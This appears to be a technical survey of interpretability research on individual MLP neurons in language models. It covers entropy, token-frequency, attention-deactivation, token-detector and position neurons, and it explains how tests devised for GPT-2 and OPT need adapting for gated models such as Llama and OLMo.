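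Clipping isn't generally safe for gated neurons. Reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's output unchanged, but activations above the average become activations below it, so clipping removes a different half of the neuron's behaviour. It worked for 31.3228 because the activations that raised entropy happened to be the high ones. A tester should clip from above and from below in separate runs and report both results. Replacing every activation with the average avoids the problem, since the average changes sign too.

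Entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B also respond to repeated text, as those in GPT-2 Small do. When a passage repeats earlier text, a model can predict the next token by copying, and it becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and found that, in both models, entropy neurons had some of the largest changes in activation of any last-layer neurons during the repeat. In GPT-2 Small, clipping neuron 11.2378 during the repeat reduced entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been making the model much less confident. They traced its activation partly to induction heads, the attention heads that find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it. When they forced the strongest such head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell substantially. The published LLaMA2 results don't include this test, so it isn't clear whether induction heads also drive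 its entropy neurons.

### Why long output vectors are a poor guide in Llama 3

Searches in GPT-2 usually look for neurons with long output vectors. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) found that this criterion fails in Llama-3-8B, where the last-layer neurons with the lowest variance and highest ρ had shorter output vectors than the other neurons, rather than longer ones as in GPT-2.

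A gated neuron's output vector, w_out, can be short for no functional reason, since a longer w_in can make up for it. This doesn't work in a GPT-2 neuron, because lengthening w_in changes where the neuron's input falls on the GELU curve. A length criterion for gated neurons should therefore multiply the length of w_out by the average size of the activation.

Tighidet and colleagues dropped the length criterion and selected neurons by variance and ρ alone. They chose 6 to about 14 neurons in each of five models. This avoids missing the Llama neurons, but it could include neurons that point in the right direction but write too little to matter.

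Tighidet and colleagues then tested whether the neurons stop a model from copying false statements. A typical prompt would be "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can continue with the answer in the prompt, with the answer it learned in training, or with something else. They held the selected neurons at a constant activation and counted how many answers moved between these categories. As a control, they did the same with 100 random sets of last-layer neurons, each the same size as the selected set.

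The table gives the share of answers that changed category. The number in brackets is that share's percentile among the random sets. Each column shows the results for one value at which the activations were fixed, with the last two values limited to the range that occurs on real prompts.

| Model | Gated | Mean | Median | Mean + 3 standard deviations | Mean − 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
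| GPT-2 Small | no | 0.3% (98) | 0.2% (99) | 7.8% (99) | 0.5% (100) |
| Pythia 1.4B | no | 0.1% (92.5) | 0.1% (74.5) | 1.5% (100) | 0.1% (96.5) |
| Phi-1.5 | no | 1.0% (99) | 1.1% (99) | 1.0% (95) | 1.2% (99) |
| Llama-3-8B | yes | 0.5% (99) | 0.1% (84) | 99.5% (99) | 0.9% (87) |
| Mistral 7B | yes | 0.5% (91) | 0.5% (92) | 2.3% (84) | 11.1% (99) |

With the mean, the selected neurons had more effect than nearly all the random sets in GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Llama, but the evidence was weaker in Mistral and Pythia. Llama's result ranges from 0.1% to 99.5% depending on the value chosen, and with the median its neurons no longer stand out clearly. Adding three standard deviations has no consistent meaning in a gated model, because each neuron's sign is arbitrary. It may make one neuron lengthen the residual stream and another shorten it.

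Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from the context. The Llama results support this only in part. When Llama had first given neither the answer in the prompt nor the one from training, it switched to the answer in the prompt 6.2% of the time, compared with 0.2% in the control sets. But it also switched to the answer from training 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.1%. When it had first given the answer from training, it switched to the answer in the prompt only 0.5% of the time, less than the 0.9% in the control sets. Mistral, however, made this last switch more often than in the control sets, 2.2% of the time compared with 0.6%.

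This experiment may also not measure the entropy mechanism at all, because the models always chose the top-ranked token. Shrinking every logit by the same factor doesn't change which token is on top, and the final normalisation in Llama and Mistral has no offset that could alter this. Besides this scaling, last-layer neurons can affect the output only through their direct effect on the logits. Apart from rounding errors, every changed answer in those two models must therefore come from the direct effect, which is small for an ideal entropy neuron. The results show that the selected neurons aren't pure entropy neurons, but they don't show how much these neurons affect confidence. Freezing the normalisation in Llama-3-8B and Mistral would show that.

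### OLMo and post-trained models

Entropy neurons appear to be very rare in OLMo-7B. Gerstner and Schütze counted six neurons as entropy or attention-deactivation neurons, and only two of them are entropy neurons. OLMo was trained without dropout, so a small number of entropy neurons would fit Stolfo and colleagues' hypothesis. But any count depends on the cutoff, so a strict cutoff could also explain the small number. Plotting ρ for every last-layer neuron in both OLMo and LLaMA2, with the same percentage of directions in the null space, would allow a fairer comparison.

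Most people use models further trained to follow instructions, and this training often makes the models more confident. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether changes in entropy neurons cause this. They compared the original and further-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each version, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the longest output vectors and selected the 10 with the lowest variance. The two versions of each model shared 8 to 10 of these neurons, and Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence.

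That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, which comes from comparing weights, without ablations. The same neuron with the same output vector could activate much more or less after further training. The initial filter also favours long output vectors, the criterion that failed in Llama-3-8B. And because the procedure always returns 10 neurons, it can't show that a model has any entropy neurons. The overlap does suggest that further training leaves this part of the weights mostly unchanged, so a weight search on a chat version of a model should find nearly the same candidates as one on the original.

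### Token-frequency neurons

The test for token-frequency neurons works like the frozen-normalisation test, except that the tester holds constant the part of the logits that follows overall token frequencies rather than the divisor.

Stolfo and colleagues first count how often each token occurs in the training text. The frequency direction is the logarithm of each token's frequency, minus the average of these logarithms over the vocabulary:

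v_t = ln(p_t) − average of ln(p)

In a vocabulary of three tokens with frequencies of 70%, 20% and 10%, v is (1.07, −0.19, −0.88). Adding a positive multiple of v to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely.

The next step is to ablate a neuron and then restore the part of the logits that lies along v. If l is the vector of original logits and l′ the vector after ablation, the restored logits are

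l′ + [(l·v − l′·v) / |v|²] · v

Suppose the original logits are (2, 1, 0) and ablating a neuron changes them to (1.5, 1.1, 0.4). The factor in square brackets is 0.46, and the restored logits are (2.00, 1.01, −0.01), almost the same as the originals. Nearly all of this neuron's effect therefore went through the frequency direction. Across many tokens, the tester again computes 1 minus the ratio of direct to total effect, where the direct effect is now the change in loss that remains after restoring the logits.

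A token-frequency neuron should also change the distance between the model's prediction and the overall token frequencies. Stolfo and colleagues measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. This measurement isn't enough by itself to identify a token-frequency neuron, because an entropy neuron also changes the distance by making the prediction more or less confident, and less confident predictions tend to be closer to the overall frequencies.

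The results for token-frequency neurons cover GPT-2 Small and the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia. In GPT-2 Small and the larger Pythia model, the frequency direction accounted for about 60% of the effect of the strongest neurons. In both Pythia models, ablating token-frequency neurons changed the distance about as much as ablating some entropy neurons did. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons had a considerably larger effect, so the relative effects of the two families vary even among ungated models.

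All three models are ungated, so these results don't show whether the family carries over to gated models. The test needs little adaptation, since an ablation includes the activation's actual sign and the test uses the size of the change in loss, whether the loss rises or falls. The direction of the output vector, however, can be misleading even in an ungated model. Stolfo and colleagues' main example, neuron 23.417 in Pythia 410M, writes against the frequency direction but brings predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. In a gated model, the output vector's sign is also arbitrary, so a tester should decide whether a neuron moves predictions towards or away from the token frequencies by measuring the distance between the two with and without the neuron.

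The main obstacle is that the developers of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen haven't released their training data, so a tester would have to estimate token frequencies from other text. Stolfo and colleagues did this for GPT-2, using 500 million tokens from a public imitation of its training set. This is riskier with a large vocabulary, because each token counts equally in v, however rare it is, and many of Gemma's roughly 256,000 tokens would occur only a few times or never in a sample of that size. The tester would also need a rule for unseen tokens, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. OLMo is the natural first choice among gated models because it avoids most of these problems: its training data is public, and its vocabulary is about the same size as GPT-2's.

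### Attention-deactivation neurons

An attention head computes a query from the residual stream at the current position and a key from the stream at each earlier position. The dot product of the query and a key determines how much attention the key's position gets. If a neuron changes the query so that it better matches the first token's key, attention shifts to that token and the head's output shrinks.

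Gurnee and colleagues score each pair of a neuron and a later head by

h = (W_Q·w_out) · k_first

where W_Q is the matrix that computes the head's query, k_first is the key of the marker that opens the text, and w_out is rescaled to length 1. A positive score means that a positive activation increases attention to the marker.

Suppose the score is 2 and the neuron contributes a vector of length 3 to the head's normalised input. The dot product rises by 6. GPT-2 Medium divides the dot product by 8 before applying softmax, so the ratio of attention on the marker to attention on everything else is multiplied by e^0.75, or about 2.1. If the marker had 50% of the attention before, it now has 68%. With a negative activation of the same size, it would have 32%.

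A high score isn't convincing on its own, because GPT-2 Medium has about 18 million pairs of a neuron and a later attention head. The largest of that many random draws from a normal distribution would be more than five standard deviations above the mean. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared the scores with those of random directions and tested the strongest candidates with an ablation.

For neuron 3594 in layer 4, they removed the neuron's contribution only from the input of head 0 in layer 5. They sampled tokens from the second half of each text, because a head with few earlier tokens can give odd results. Where the neuron had been active, removing it reduced the head's attention to the marker and made the head's output larger, which confirms both parts of the definition. They give five more examples of neurons that switch heads on or off.

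In a gated model the sign of h is arbitrary, so testers should rank neurons by the absolute value of h. A single gated neuron could switch an attention head off in some contexts and on in others, so testers should ablate positive and negative activations separately.

The rotary positions used by most gated models require another change, unrelated to the gate. These models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the match between a query and the first token's key varies with the distance between them. A neuron can therefore score high 10 tokens into a text and low at 500. The tester should include the rotation in the formula and calculate the score at several distances. Pythia has rotary positions but no gate, so it is a good control.

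The tester also needs to check that the model's heads use the first token in this way. Baroni and colleagues found that 55% of GPT-2's heads gave it at least 30% of their attention. Removing LayerNorm reduced the proportion of such heads to 45%, so this pattern depends partly on the normalisation. A model with fewer such heads has fewer that attention-deactivation neurons could act on, whatever kind of feed-forward layer it has.

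Gerstner and Schütze assigned four neurons in OLMo-7B to the attention-deactivation family. This family may therefore exist in gated models, but four neurons are very weak evidence. A tester could start with these four and repeat the GPT-2 ablation on the attention heads for which they score highest, to check whether the heads' output shrinks when the neurons are active.

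## Testing for token detectors and other families defined by their inputs

To find token detectors, a tester has to run the model and record how each neuron responds to every token. OPT's ReLU clearly shows when a neuron is active. In a gated model, the tester has to choose a definition of "active", and that choice can cause the test to miss a perfect detector.

### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

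Voita and colleagues studied OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on text that included Wikipedia, Reddit posts, mathematics problems and code, and recorded only whether each neuron was active.

In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of more than 20 million tokens. Dead neurons appeared only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Some may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly process words and short phrases, which are few enough that a large model can have separate neurons for many of them and still have neurons left unused.

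Their rule for token detectors has three steps:

1. Keep a neuron if one to five tokens account for at least 95% of its activations.
2. Of the tokens that activate it, keep those on which it is active at least 95% of the time.
3. Check that these remaining tokens still account for at least 95% of its activations.

Suppose a neuron is active 1,000 times, and 970 of those are on "weather". If "weather" occurs 1,000 times in the text, the neuron is active on 97% of them and passes. If "weather" occurs 2,000 times, the neuron is active on fewer than half of them and fails, because something besides the word must affect whether it activates.

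The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, or about 0.2% of its neurons. Each layer mostly detected tokens that the layers below it had not, so the detectors covered more than 10,000 tokens in total but no more than about 1,500 in any one layer. Voita and colleagues also found trigram detectors, using a similar rule for sequences of three tokens. The number of trigrams covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

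More than 80% of the token detectors suppressed the tokens that activated them. The "weather" neuron, for example, promoted "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow "weather", and suppressed "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues interpret this as removing the current word from the residual stream as the stream turns into a prediction of the next one.

### How GPT-2's neurons got their labels

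GPT-2's neurons almost never have an activation of exactly zero, so Gurnee and colleagues used a test that doesn't need a cutoff. They gave every token in a text several hundred yes-or-no labels, such as whether it is all capitals or a plural noun. A neuron's score for a label is the share of its activation's variance that disappears when we split the tokens by that label, the same measure as for vocabulary effects.

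Suppose a text has ten tokens, two of which are "school". If a neuron's activation is 4 on both and 0 on the other eight, the activation doesn't vary within either group and the score is 1. If the activation is also 4 on one of the other eight tokens, the total variance is 3.36, the variance among those eight is 1.75, and the score falls to 0.58.

The unigram neurons that this test identified were mostly in the first two layers, and many had near-duplicates that responded to the same token. Some duplicates differed in detail. For example, the token "an" can be a word, the start of "anagram" or the middle of "Gigantism", and the neurons for it didn't all respond to these cases in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons extend the token's embedding, which is too small to hold all the information the model needs about the token. Very few of the duplicates had nearly the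 same weights, so they may respond differently on rarer text.

Alphabet neurons are unigram neurons that respond most strongly to a single letter and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. The ones that recurred across the five copies of GPT-2 Medium covered 18 of the 26 letters.

One neuron seemed to respond to whether the previous token contained a comma, so Gurnee and colleagues reran the tests with every label shifted one token later. They found many more previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6. They also found neurons for grammatical features at all depths, and neurons for topics such as places in Canada or Japan.

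Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the start of a text. Voita and colleagues left this marker out of their counts because it accounted for most of the activations of many neurons, and a tester should do the same for gated models.

### The label test on a gated neuron

The score above equals the squared correlation between the label and the activation, so it measures only whether the average activation differs between inputs with and without the label. A gated neuron can detect a token perfectly even when these two averages are equal.

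Suppose 10 of 100 tokens are "school". On those tokens, a SwiGLU neuron's gate value is always 3, and its input value is 2 on half of them and −2 on the other half. On the other 90 tokens, the gate value is always −6, and the input value is 1 on half of them and −1 on the other half.

| Number tested | On "school" | On other tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value | 3 | −6 | 1 |
| Input value | 2 or −2 | 1 or −1 | 0 |
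| Activation | 5.7 or −5.7 | about 0.01 or −0.01 | 0 |
| Size of the activation, ignoring sign | 5.7 | about 0.01 | 1 |

This neuron writes strongly on every "school" and almost nothing on other tokens, yet its activation scores 0 because the positive and negative values cancel. The gate detects the token, and the input value determines how strongly the neuron writes and in which direction. A tester who runs the label test only on the activation would miss this neuron.

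Testing each sign combination separately can show what the input value responds to. The tester should set the activation to zero on tokens outside the combination rather than drop them. In the example, every token with a positive gate value is "school", so dropping the rest would leave nothing to compare. With the zeros, the "school" label scores 0.47 when both values are positive and 0.47 when only the gate value is. Each combination evidently covers only part of what the label describes, so the next step is to try narrower labels. If the input value is positive only in "high school", the label "school after high" would score 1 when both values are positive.

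Neuron 25.8607 in OLMo-7B activates on "Paris", and all three of its weight vectors relate to cities. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that when the gate opens but the input value doesn't confirm that the text is about a city, the neuron promotes other readings, such as "Paris" meaning the French government. This is a hypothesis based on a quick look at the weights.

The two signs can also belong to different tokens. When the gate value is well above zero, the activation is roughly the gate value g times the input value u, and

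g · u = ¼ · [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

A large positive activation therefore needs a large g + u, and a large negative one needs a large g − u. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* treats every gated neuron as two detectors, one that reads the sum of the gate and input vectors and one that reads their difference. These two directions are roughly perpendicular. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found a neuron in layer 30 that activates most positively on the English word "it" and most negatively on Russian nouns and pronouns, so calling it an "it" detector would leave out its negative activations.

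Published results differ in which number they use. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) compares gated neurons with ReLU and GELU neurons using only the gate's activation, since the gate is the main source of nonlinearity. This works for finding what switches a neuron on, but it would not distinguish the contexts where the "school" neuron adds from those where it subtracts.

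### When a gated neuron is active, and when it is dead

Voita and colleagues' rule requires classifying a neuron as active or inactive on every token. Counting a gated neuron as active whenever its gate value is positive is simple but unreliable, because a large input value can make up for a small gate value. *SGA-Sparse* (2026) shows how much the input value matters in Llama 3.2 3B. When only 15% of the neurons in each layer could run at each token, without adapting the model, choosing them by the size of the input value gave an average accuracy 9.8 percentage points higher than choosing them by the gate value.

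A better definition uses the size of the activation. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* counts only the 50 or so largest activations in a layer at each token as active. But a neuron can drop out of the top 50 because other neurons became more active. A fixed cutoff on the length of the vector the neuron writes avoids this. With either definition, the tester should try several cutoffs and report how the number of detectors changes.

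"Dead" needs a new definition too, since Swish almost never returns exactly zero. A neuron whose gate value stays around −1 never opens its gate, but it isn't dead because it still writes weakly. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* found that some neurons help the model process grammar in this negative range. A neuron can be counted as dead if the length of the vector it writes never exceeds a small fraction, such as 1%, of the typical length of the layer's whole output.

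The definition of a dead neuron has to include the number of tokens tested. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), which trains models with a penalty that pushes activations to zero, counts a neuron as dead if it is never active during one training step of about a million tokens. By that count, more than 30% of neurons were dead at the recommended penalty. A neuron that is active once per million tokens on average has a 37% chance of looking dead in a sample of that size, but almost no chance of looking dead in the 20 million tokens that Voita and colleagues used.

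OPT is also the wrong baseline for judging what a gate does to dead neurons, because it uses ReLU. If a ReLU neuron is at zero on all its training text, training no longer adjusts its weights, so it can't recover. GELU and Swish let a small training signal through even for negative values. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Swish produced practically no exact zeros, while switching to ReLU for a final stage of training set 80% of values to zero. These are zeros at individual tokens, and a neuron at zero on most tokens needn't be dead. If Llama has fewer dead neurons than OPT, the absence of ReLU is enough to explain the difference. Pythia is a fairer comparison, with the same cutoff and text.

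A tester could make a first count of dead neurons in OLMo-7B without running the model. The GLUScope dataset lists each neuron's most extreme activations, and multiplying the largest by the length of the neuron's output vector shows whether the neuron's output was ever substantial.

### Position neurons in a model without position vectors

Some neurons respond to how far into the text a token is, whatever the token. Voita and colleagues found them by calculating the mutual information between a neuron's being active and the position:

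I = (1/T) · Σ over p of [ f_p · ln(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · ln((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of positions (2,048 in their texts), f_p is how often the neuron is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. A neuron that is active half the time at every position scores 0, while one that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69. Voita and colleagues counted neurons above 0.05 as positional. This cutoff misses neurons that are active over only a few positions, since a neuron that is always active at the first ten positions and never elsewhere scores only 0.03.

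Some of these neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the text goes on. The smallest OPT model has ten of them in its second layer, with staggered ranges that together cover every position. This type was the most common in models below 6.7 billion parameters, and the larger models had none. GPT-2 also has position neurons, mainly in its first three layers.

The formula works for a gated neuron once the tester chooses a definition of "active". The harder problem is that Llama uses rotary position embeddings, so its residual stream lacks the position vectors that neurons in GPT-2 and OPT can read.

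Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that position doesn't affect the neurons in Llama-3-8B's first layer. That conclusion is reasonable for the single numbers they studied but too strong for longer text. The first attention layer runs before the first MLP, and as *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* points out, its output to the residual stream already contains information about position. For example, if a head spreads its attention evenly, the marker that opens the text gets 10% of it at position 10 and 1% at position 100. A neuron that responds to the marker's contribution could therefore activate differently at early and late positions.

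An experiment by Voita and colleagues shows that models can develop position neurons without position vectors. They trained two 125-million-parameter models, one with position vectors and one with no position encoding. The second still had strong position neurons, including some that were active only before or only after a certain position, but none of the alternating type.

Llama may well have position neurons of this broader kind. If it has no alternating ones, at least three things besides the gate could explain their absence: rotary position embeddings, model size and length of training. In the smallest OPT model, alternating neurons were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 150,000. A small Pythia model would again be a good control.

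### Names in OLMo and numbers in Llama

Gerstner and Schütze list eleven neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that activate on particular names, including "Philippines", "Denmark", "Vietnam", "Xbox" and "iPhone". They noticed these neurons by chance and don't report how often each one activates on its name or on anything else. The neurons look like token detectors, but nobody has checked them against the two 95% conditions.

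The weights hint at whether the neurons suppress the names they detect. In the table, a minus sign means the vector points away from the tokens. The last column gives the effect the weights imply when the neuron activates on its name.

| Neuron | Activates on | w_gate | w_in | w_out | Implied effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5772 | "Egypt" | Egypt | Egypt | Egypt | adds "Egypt" |
| 4.6517 | "Ireland" | Ireland | Ireland | Ireland | adds "Ireland" |
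| 4.10882 | "Italy" | Italy, Rome | −(Italy, Rome) | −Italy | adds "Italy" |
| 29.4101 | "YouTube" | YouTube | YouTube | −YouTube | subtracts "YouTube" |

The "Italy" neuron should add "Italy", because its input and output vectors both point away from "Italy" and its activation should therefore be negative. In OPT, an output vector pointing away from "Italy" would mean suppression. The "YouTube" neuron is like most of OPT's detectors in that it lowers "YouTube" and promotes words such as "views" and "channels". However, it is in layer 29 of 32, while OPT's detectors are in the first half of the layers.

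All eleven layer-4 neurons write roughly along their input vectors. They may therefore do the opposite of what most early detectors do in OPT, which would fit the later position of depletion neurons in gated models. Eleven neurons that weren't randomly sampled aren't enough to establish this, and the "again" neuron in the same model shows that signs inferred from weights can be wrong on real text. A proper check would multiply the activation by the dot product of w_out and the trigger's vector, and average this over every occurrence of the trigger. A negative average means suppression, and flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change the result.

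In early layers, the trigger's vector should come from the input embeddings, because the residual stream there still mostly represents the current token. Gerstner and Schütze used input embeddings for the layer-4 readings in the table. OPT's input and output embeddings are tied, so either gives the same vector.

The evidence is better for numbers than for names, because Nikankin and colleagues tested numbers systematically. They gave Llama-3-8B the numbers from 0 to 300 as single tokens and recorded the activations of the first-layer neurons that mattered most for arithmetic. Neuron 6206 responds to numbers near 17 or 170, neuron 7101 to numbers above 100, and neuron 8969 to numbers that end in 8. About 1% of the layer's neurons were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons add numerical information to each token's embedding, much as Gurnee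 and colleagues suggest for unigram neurons in GPT-2.

These neurons aren't token detectors by the OPT rule, since neuron 7101 responds to 200 different tokens in the range tested. They might also respond to ordinary words, which the experiment didn't include.

In later layers, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to a property of the whole calculation, such as a subtraction whose answer lies between 150 and 180. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one simple rule. A neuron matched a rule if the calculations that fit the rule overlapped by at least 60% with an equal number of calculations that activated the neuron most. They report similar results for Llama-3-70B and for two ungated models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, so neurons of this kind exist in models with and without a gate.

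In Llama, however, the matching method can mislabel neurons when a rule is about only one of the numbers in a calculation, because it ranks calculations by the raw activation, whose sign is arbitrary. For example, if a neuron had strong negative activations when the first number was even and near-zero activations otherwise, its highest activations would all be on odd numbers. Rules about the answer avoid this problem because the method multiplies the activation by the neuron's effect on the answer's logit.

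Newly written text is a good further check on any label. Avrahamy and colleagues tested descriptions based on components of the gate vector in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For each description, they had a language model write 40 texts that fit it and 40 that didn't, then checked whether the neuron's highest activation was reliably greater on the first set. In layer 18 of Llama, 71% of descriptions passed, compared with 25% for a random baseline, which is high enough that the pass rate would be misleading without it. For a gated neuron, the tester should also compare the lowest activations, since a detector that responds with negative activations would fail a test that used only the highest.

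### Phrase detectors and the missing count

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* comes closest to a systematic search for phrase detectors in gated models. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases from web text, it looked for the neuron that best indicated the phrase. These neurons separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly, with an average AUC of 0.988. (AUC is the chance that a random example with the phrase scores higher than one without it.) But the text that activated each neuron most strongly was the target phrase in close to 0% of cases.

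Both results can be true because any given phrase is rare. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, and a neuron is active on 95% of its occurrences and on 5% of all other tokens. The neuron separates the phrase from other tokens well, but it activates on something else about 5,000 times for every time it activates on the phrase. Voita and colleagues' rule would reject it at the first step, while a tester who relies on AUC would wrongly report it as a detector for the phrase.

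The near-zero result doesn't show that a gate prevents phrase detectors. Gemma 4 26B A4B, a gated model that divides its neurons among many specialised blocks and uses only some blocks for each token, had a matching neuron for 20.1% of the phrases. The study attributes this to the model's much larger number of neurons. Phrase detectors were also much more common in the largest OPT models. The experiment also provides little evidence about single-word detectors, because a neuron that responds to "York" in any context would count as a failure for "New York".

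Whether a neuron counts as a word detector or a phrase detector depends partly on the tokenizer. A neuron for "weather" counts as a phrase detector in a model that splits the word, so totals from models with very different vocabularies, such as Llama 2 and Gemma, aren't directly comparable. Grouping tokens into whole words before applying the 95% conditions would make the comparison fairer.

No one seems to have published a count of token detectors, phrase detectors, dead neurons or position neurons in Llama, Gemma, Qwen or OLMo comparable to the OPT study's. The isolated examples show that gated models have neurons for particular names and numerical patterns, but not how common such neurons are or whether most of them suppress the tokens that activate them.

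OLMo-7B and Pythia 6.9B are a sensible pair for a first count. For OLMo, the GLUScope dataset can supply a shortlist of neurons whose 16 strongest examples in some sign combination are all on variants of one word. The dataset can't confirm that these neurons are token detectors, because it doesn't record the occurrences of the word on which the neuron stayed inactive. To confirm them, the tester has to run both models on the same text and apply the 95% conditions to each sign of the activation separately.

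## Comparing what a neuron reads with what it writes

Most token detectors in OPT suppress the token they detect, so what they write opposes what they read. Gerstner and Schütze extended this kind of comparison to every neuron in a gated model, using only the cosines between each neuron's three weight vectors. The pattern they found across layers looks like the reverse of GPT-2's, and they concluded that gated models have a different internal structure. The weights seem to differ, but measurements on real text suggest that the neurons' average behaviour differs much less.

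### Six classes from two cosines

In GPT-2, cos(w_in, w_out) alone distinguishes enrichment neurons (positive) from depletion neurons (negative). A value near zero means the neuron writes something other than what it reads.

A gated neuron reads two directions, so Gerstner and Schütze compare the output vector with both. They keep the sign of cos(w_in, w_out) but take the absolute value of cos(w_gate, w_out), because its sign is arbitrary in a gated neuron. They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value is above 0.5.

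The examples in the table use two directions in the residual stream. "Review" means that "review" is a likely next token, and "verb" means that some verb is likely next.

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | Example with an open gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | reads "review" with both vectors and adds more "review" |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | reads "review" with both vectors and subtracts "review" |
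| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | if a verb is likely, strengthens whatever the stream holds for or against "review" |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | if a verb is likely, weakens whatever the stream holds for or against "review" |
| Proportional change | near 0 | above 0.5 | if "review" is likely, adds "review" when a verb is likely and subtracts it when a verb is unlikely |
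| Orthogonal output | near 0 | below 0.5 | reads "review" and "verb" but writes a third direction, such as "book" |

When the gate value is slightly negative, Swish reverses the sign of the activation. A conditional enrichment neuron then weakly depletes, and a conditional depletion neuron weakly enriches.

The third cosine, between the gate and input vectors, doesn't affect the neuron's class, but Gerstner and Schütze call the neuron atypical if this cosine doesn't fit the other two. For example, the gate and input vectors may be perpendicular while the output vector lies halfway between them. The output vector's cosine with each is then 0.71, so the neuron is an atypical enrichment neuron.

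Real neurons rarely come close to the ideal cases. Gurnee and colleagues found that the input-output cosine in GPT-2 stays between about −0.8 and 0.8, and the gated models have a similar limit. At a cosine of 0.8, 64% of the output vector's squared length lies along the direction the neuron reads, and at 0.5 only 25% does. An enrichment neuron therefore also writes something new, which may be related to what it reads, as "Dublin" is to "Ireland".

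Many labels depend on the threshold of 0.5. OLMo-7B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so two random vectors in it typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, but the scheme treats it as zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would change the class of four of the six OLMo neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined closely. The "these" neuron is classed as conditional depletion rather than depletion only because its absolute gate-output cosine is 0.4992, just below the threshold.

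### Double checking

In most gated neurons, the gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular. The two vectors can still test for the same concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking. Their example has a gate vector of (1, 0), an input vector of (0, 1) and a concept in the direction (1, 1). The gate and input vectors have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept.

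The table compares this neuron with one that has (1, 0) as both its gate and input vectors.

| Residual stream | Activation if both vectors are (1, 0) | Activation if the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| (2, 0) | +3.5 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | +3.5 | −3.5 |
| (−2, −2) | +0.5 | +0.5 |

In the first row, both neurons respond fully to the concept. The first neuron activates strongly and positively anywhere in the right half of the plane, including places that have little to do with the concept, while the second does so only in the upper right quarter. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this precision explains why most neurons have perpendicular reading vectors.

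In the lower right quarter, however, the second neuron's gate is open, and the neuron subtracts its output vector as strongly as it adds it in the upper right. Double checking narrows the region where the neuron adds its output vector but doesn't reduce how often the gate is open.

Perpendicular reading vectors aren't evidence of double checking by themselves, because random vectors in a large space are nearly perpendicular too. Any two perpendicular vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.71 with their sum, so there is always some direction that both detect. To support the claim of double checking, that direction must mean something. The "there" neuron in OLMo-7B is a good candidate. Its reading vectors are almost exactly perpendicular, but "here" is among the top tokens for both, along with "therein" for one and "in" for the other. A tester could compare each reading vector with the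 same token's unembedding vector, then repeat the comparison with gate and input vectors from different neurons.

### Twelve gated models

Gerstner and Schütze classified every neuron in 12 models: two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2, OLMo, and Qwen2.5, plus Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, and Yi-6B. Computing the cosines took less than a minute per model because it required no text.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the representative example, about 25% of neurons write a direction that they read, which puts them in one of the first five classes. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons, which make up at least one in five of all neurons in the model. The share of neurons that write what they read reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11, out of 28. In the late layers, few neurons write what they read, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

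Conditional enrichment was the main class in the early-middle layers of all 12 models. The first layer varied considerably between models, and several models, including OLMo, had a separate group of conditional depletion neurons in the middle or later-middle layers. In OLMo-7B, 45% of neurons write a direction they read, nearly twice the share in Llama-3.2-3B. Since two gated models can differ this much in the size of these classes, a similar difference between Llama and GPT-2 would be weak evidence about the effect of the gate.

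The remaining neurons, which the scheme calls orthogonal output, aren't really a separate kind. Their cosines don't cluster around zero, as those of a separate kind would. Many belong to the same clusters as the conditional enrichment or depletion neurons and fall just short of the threshold.

In all 12 models, the median of cos(w_in, w_out) is positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. The last layers therefore tend towards depletion, but most of their negative cosines are small in magnitude, so they don't consist mainly of depletion neurons. In OLMo-7B, only 3.8% of all neurons have a cosine below −0.5.

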